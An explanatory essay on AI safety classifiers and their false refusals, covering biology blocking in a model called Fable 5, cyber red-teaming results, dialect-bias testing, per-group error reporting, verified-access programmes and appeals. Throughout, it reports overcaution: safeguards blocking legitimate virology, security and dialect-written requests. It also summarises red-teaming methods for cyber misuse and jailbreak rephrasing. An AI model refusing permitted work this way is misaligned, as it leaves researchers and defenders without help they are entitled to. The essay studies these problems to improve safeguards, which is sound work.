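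Anthropic's strongest argument for a wide margin is about biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that harmless and harmful research can look alike. For example, scientists have to grow a dangerous pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, rather than delay the whole model for weeks or months and withhold its benefits from people who use it for other things.

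Blocked questions went to a less capable model, so many users still got an answer, but the loss could be large. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93% on a graduate-level science test, but only 56% when refusals by its safeguards counted as failures.

In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses, and the number of biology questions it diverted fell by about 85%. Many of the earlier false refusals were therefore avoidable. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught dangerous requests, but didn't give detection rates, so outsiders can't tell how much security, if any, it lost. The classifier still blocked professional research in areas such as virology.

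Defenders of computer networks have good reason to object to a similar margin in cybersecurity, because they lose help during an attack, when minutes matter, while the attacker can use a different model. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), from Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing, reports the results of trying 1,849 requests for cyber misuse on six models. An open-weight model gave usable offensive help 44% of the time, while every closed model stayed below 16%. This result weakens the case for blocking routine work, but not the case for blocking the skills that set Fable 5's underlying model apart, since an open-weight model may comply with a request and still be unable to find a difficult flaw.

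Widening a margin also blocks more legitimate requests. In the example with 10 million requests, suppose a wider margin raises the share of attacks caught from 95% to 99% and the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5%. The wider margin stops 40 more harmful requests but blocks 399,960 more legitimate ones, or about 10,000 for each additional harmful request stopped. A developer could reasonably accept this for biological weapons, but it is much harder to justify for a software flaw that a weaker model could find anyway.

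### Testing for unequal treatment

The most direct test uses pairs of requests that differ only in the feature that marks the group. For example, a tester could ask for help with the same server fault in Standard English and in Chicano English. Only pairs with different outcomes reveal a bias. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pairs, the classifier blocks only the dialect version in 30 and only the standard version in 10. This shows a bias against the dialect, because a classifier equally likely to block either version would produce a split at least this uneven only about 0.2% of the time.

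Paired tests, which word the same request in different dialects, need writers who know the dialect, because a model may refuse a caricature but answer real speech. If a harmful request gets through in one dialect but not another, publishing the pair also shows attackers how to rephrase it. Researchers can publish harmless pairs in full and give the harmful ones to the developer.

A second kind of test checks whether a model becomes more cautious as the danger of a request rises. Scale AI's testers write the same topic in four ways to check this, and they count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. Researchers who report a jailbreak could do something similar by sending the developer harmless requests that resemble it. The developer could then train on both, and would be less likely to block everyone who writes like the attacker.

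Balanced training data can also help. *Not Safe for All* removed the dialect gap by retraining a filter on equal amounts of all six varieties of English. Such data is scarce for many dialects, but most of the improvement came from showing the filter each dialect equally often during training. Developers can do this even with a small collection, as long as it includes some examples from each dialect.

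### Reporting both errors for each group

Developers should publish false-refusal rates by group alongside attack success rates, because either number can mislead on its own. In *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), one small model used as a moderator missed only 8% of harmful content but flagged 85% of harmless content. Another flagged only 10% of harmless content but missed 54% of harmful content. In Sabadin's tests, the larger Qwen3Guard flagged fewer harmless statements in Hindi than in any other language. False-alarm rates alone would have made Hindi speakers look like the best-treated group, although the model missed 77% of the hate aimed at them in Hindi.

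Small tests can make treatment look unequal when it isn't. If a classifier's actual false-alarm rate is 10% in each of ten languages, and testers try 100 requests per language, the best and worst results will differ by about 9 percentage points on average by chance. Sabadin's team calculates that testers need about 200 requests per language to have a good chance of detecting one language with a rate 10 points higher, and about 800 to detect one with a rate 5 points higher.

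Reporting by group could also threaten privacy. A company doesn't usually know its users' race or religion, and guessing these from their messages would create a sensitive record that could do more harm than the false refusals. It can use specially written test requests instead. To compare languages, it can also sample real traffic, since the language is visible in the text, though someone may then have to read private messages. Published results will show attackers which languages have weak protection, so a developer may need to fix the most dangerous gaps first.

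### Verified access and appeals

If a classifier can't tell a defender from an attacker by their words, the developer can check who the user is. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* loosens the cybersecurity safeguards on certain Claude models for approved users. Since October 2026 it has had three tiers. The lowest covers defensive work such as analysing malware, the middle one covers authorised break-ins, and the highest covers tests of critical infrastructure such as power grids. Independent researchers can apply only for the lowest, so a professional tester who works alone can't get the middle tier.

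Verification helps because a smaller share of verified users are likely to be malicious, so a developer can tolerate more requests that look suspicious from them. But approved accounts also become a target, since a criminal who takes one over gets the looser safeguards too. Anthropic requires extra login security and generally keeps users' data so that it can monitor for misuse. Some organisations are exempt from this retention, but ordinary applicants have to give up some privacy.

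Individual applicants need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Separately, Anthropic changed its general privacy policy in July to let it collect identity documents and templates of facial geometry from some users, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. If facial data is stolen, people can't change their face as they would a password. Researchers who work under a pseudonym, perhaps because they investigate criminals or their own government, may decide that access isn't worth the risk.

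Verification can also bring back the unfairness it is supposed to remove. In an October version of the programme's rules, Anthropic says it considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that the organisation could be compelled to hand over access. These are real security concerns, but a careful defender may be refused because of what their country's government might do. Small testing firms without an established accreditation need at least two staff with recognised certificates, which favours people who can afford the exams. Anthropic should publish approval rates by country and type of applicant, as long as the groups are large enough to protect individuals.

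Approved users still get some false refusals. In an email from September, Anthropic (2026) invites them to report any they suspect through a form and promises that staff will review the block. Rejected applicants can apply again after seven days. Both options help with a long project, but neither is much use to someone responding to an attack, who needs an answer within minutes.

Appeals have drawbacks. Reviewers may have to read confidential material, such as details of a client's unrepaired flaws. Attackers can appeal too, and they could learn from detailed explanations what gets blocked, so the developer may have to restore access without saying exactly what triggered the block. Appeals are also a biased sample of the mistakes, because people with little time or poor English are less likely to file one. The developer can correct for this by having staff review a random sample of blocked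 requests in every major language, including those that nobody complained about.
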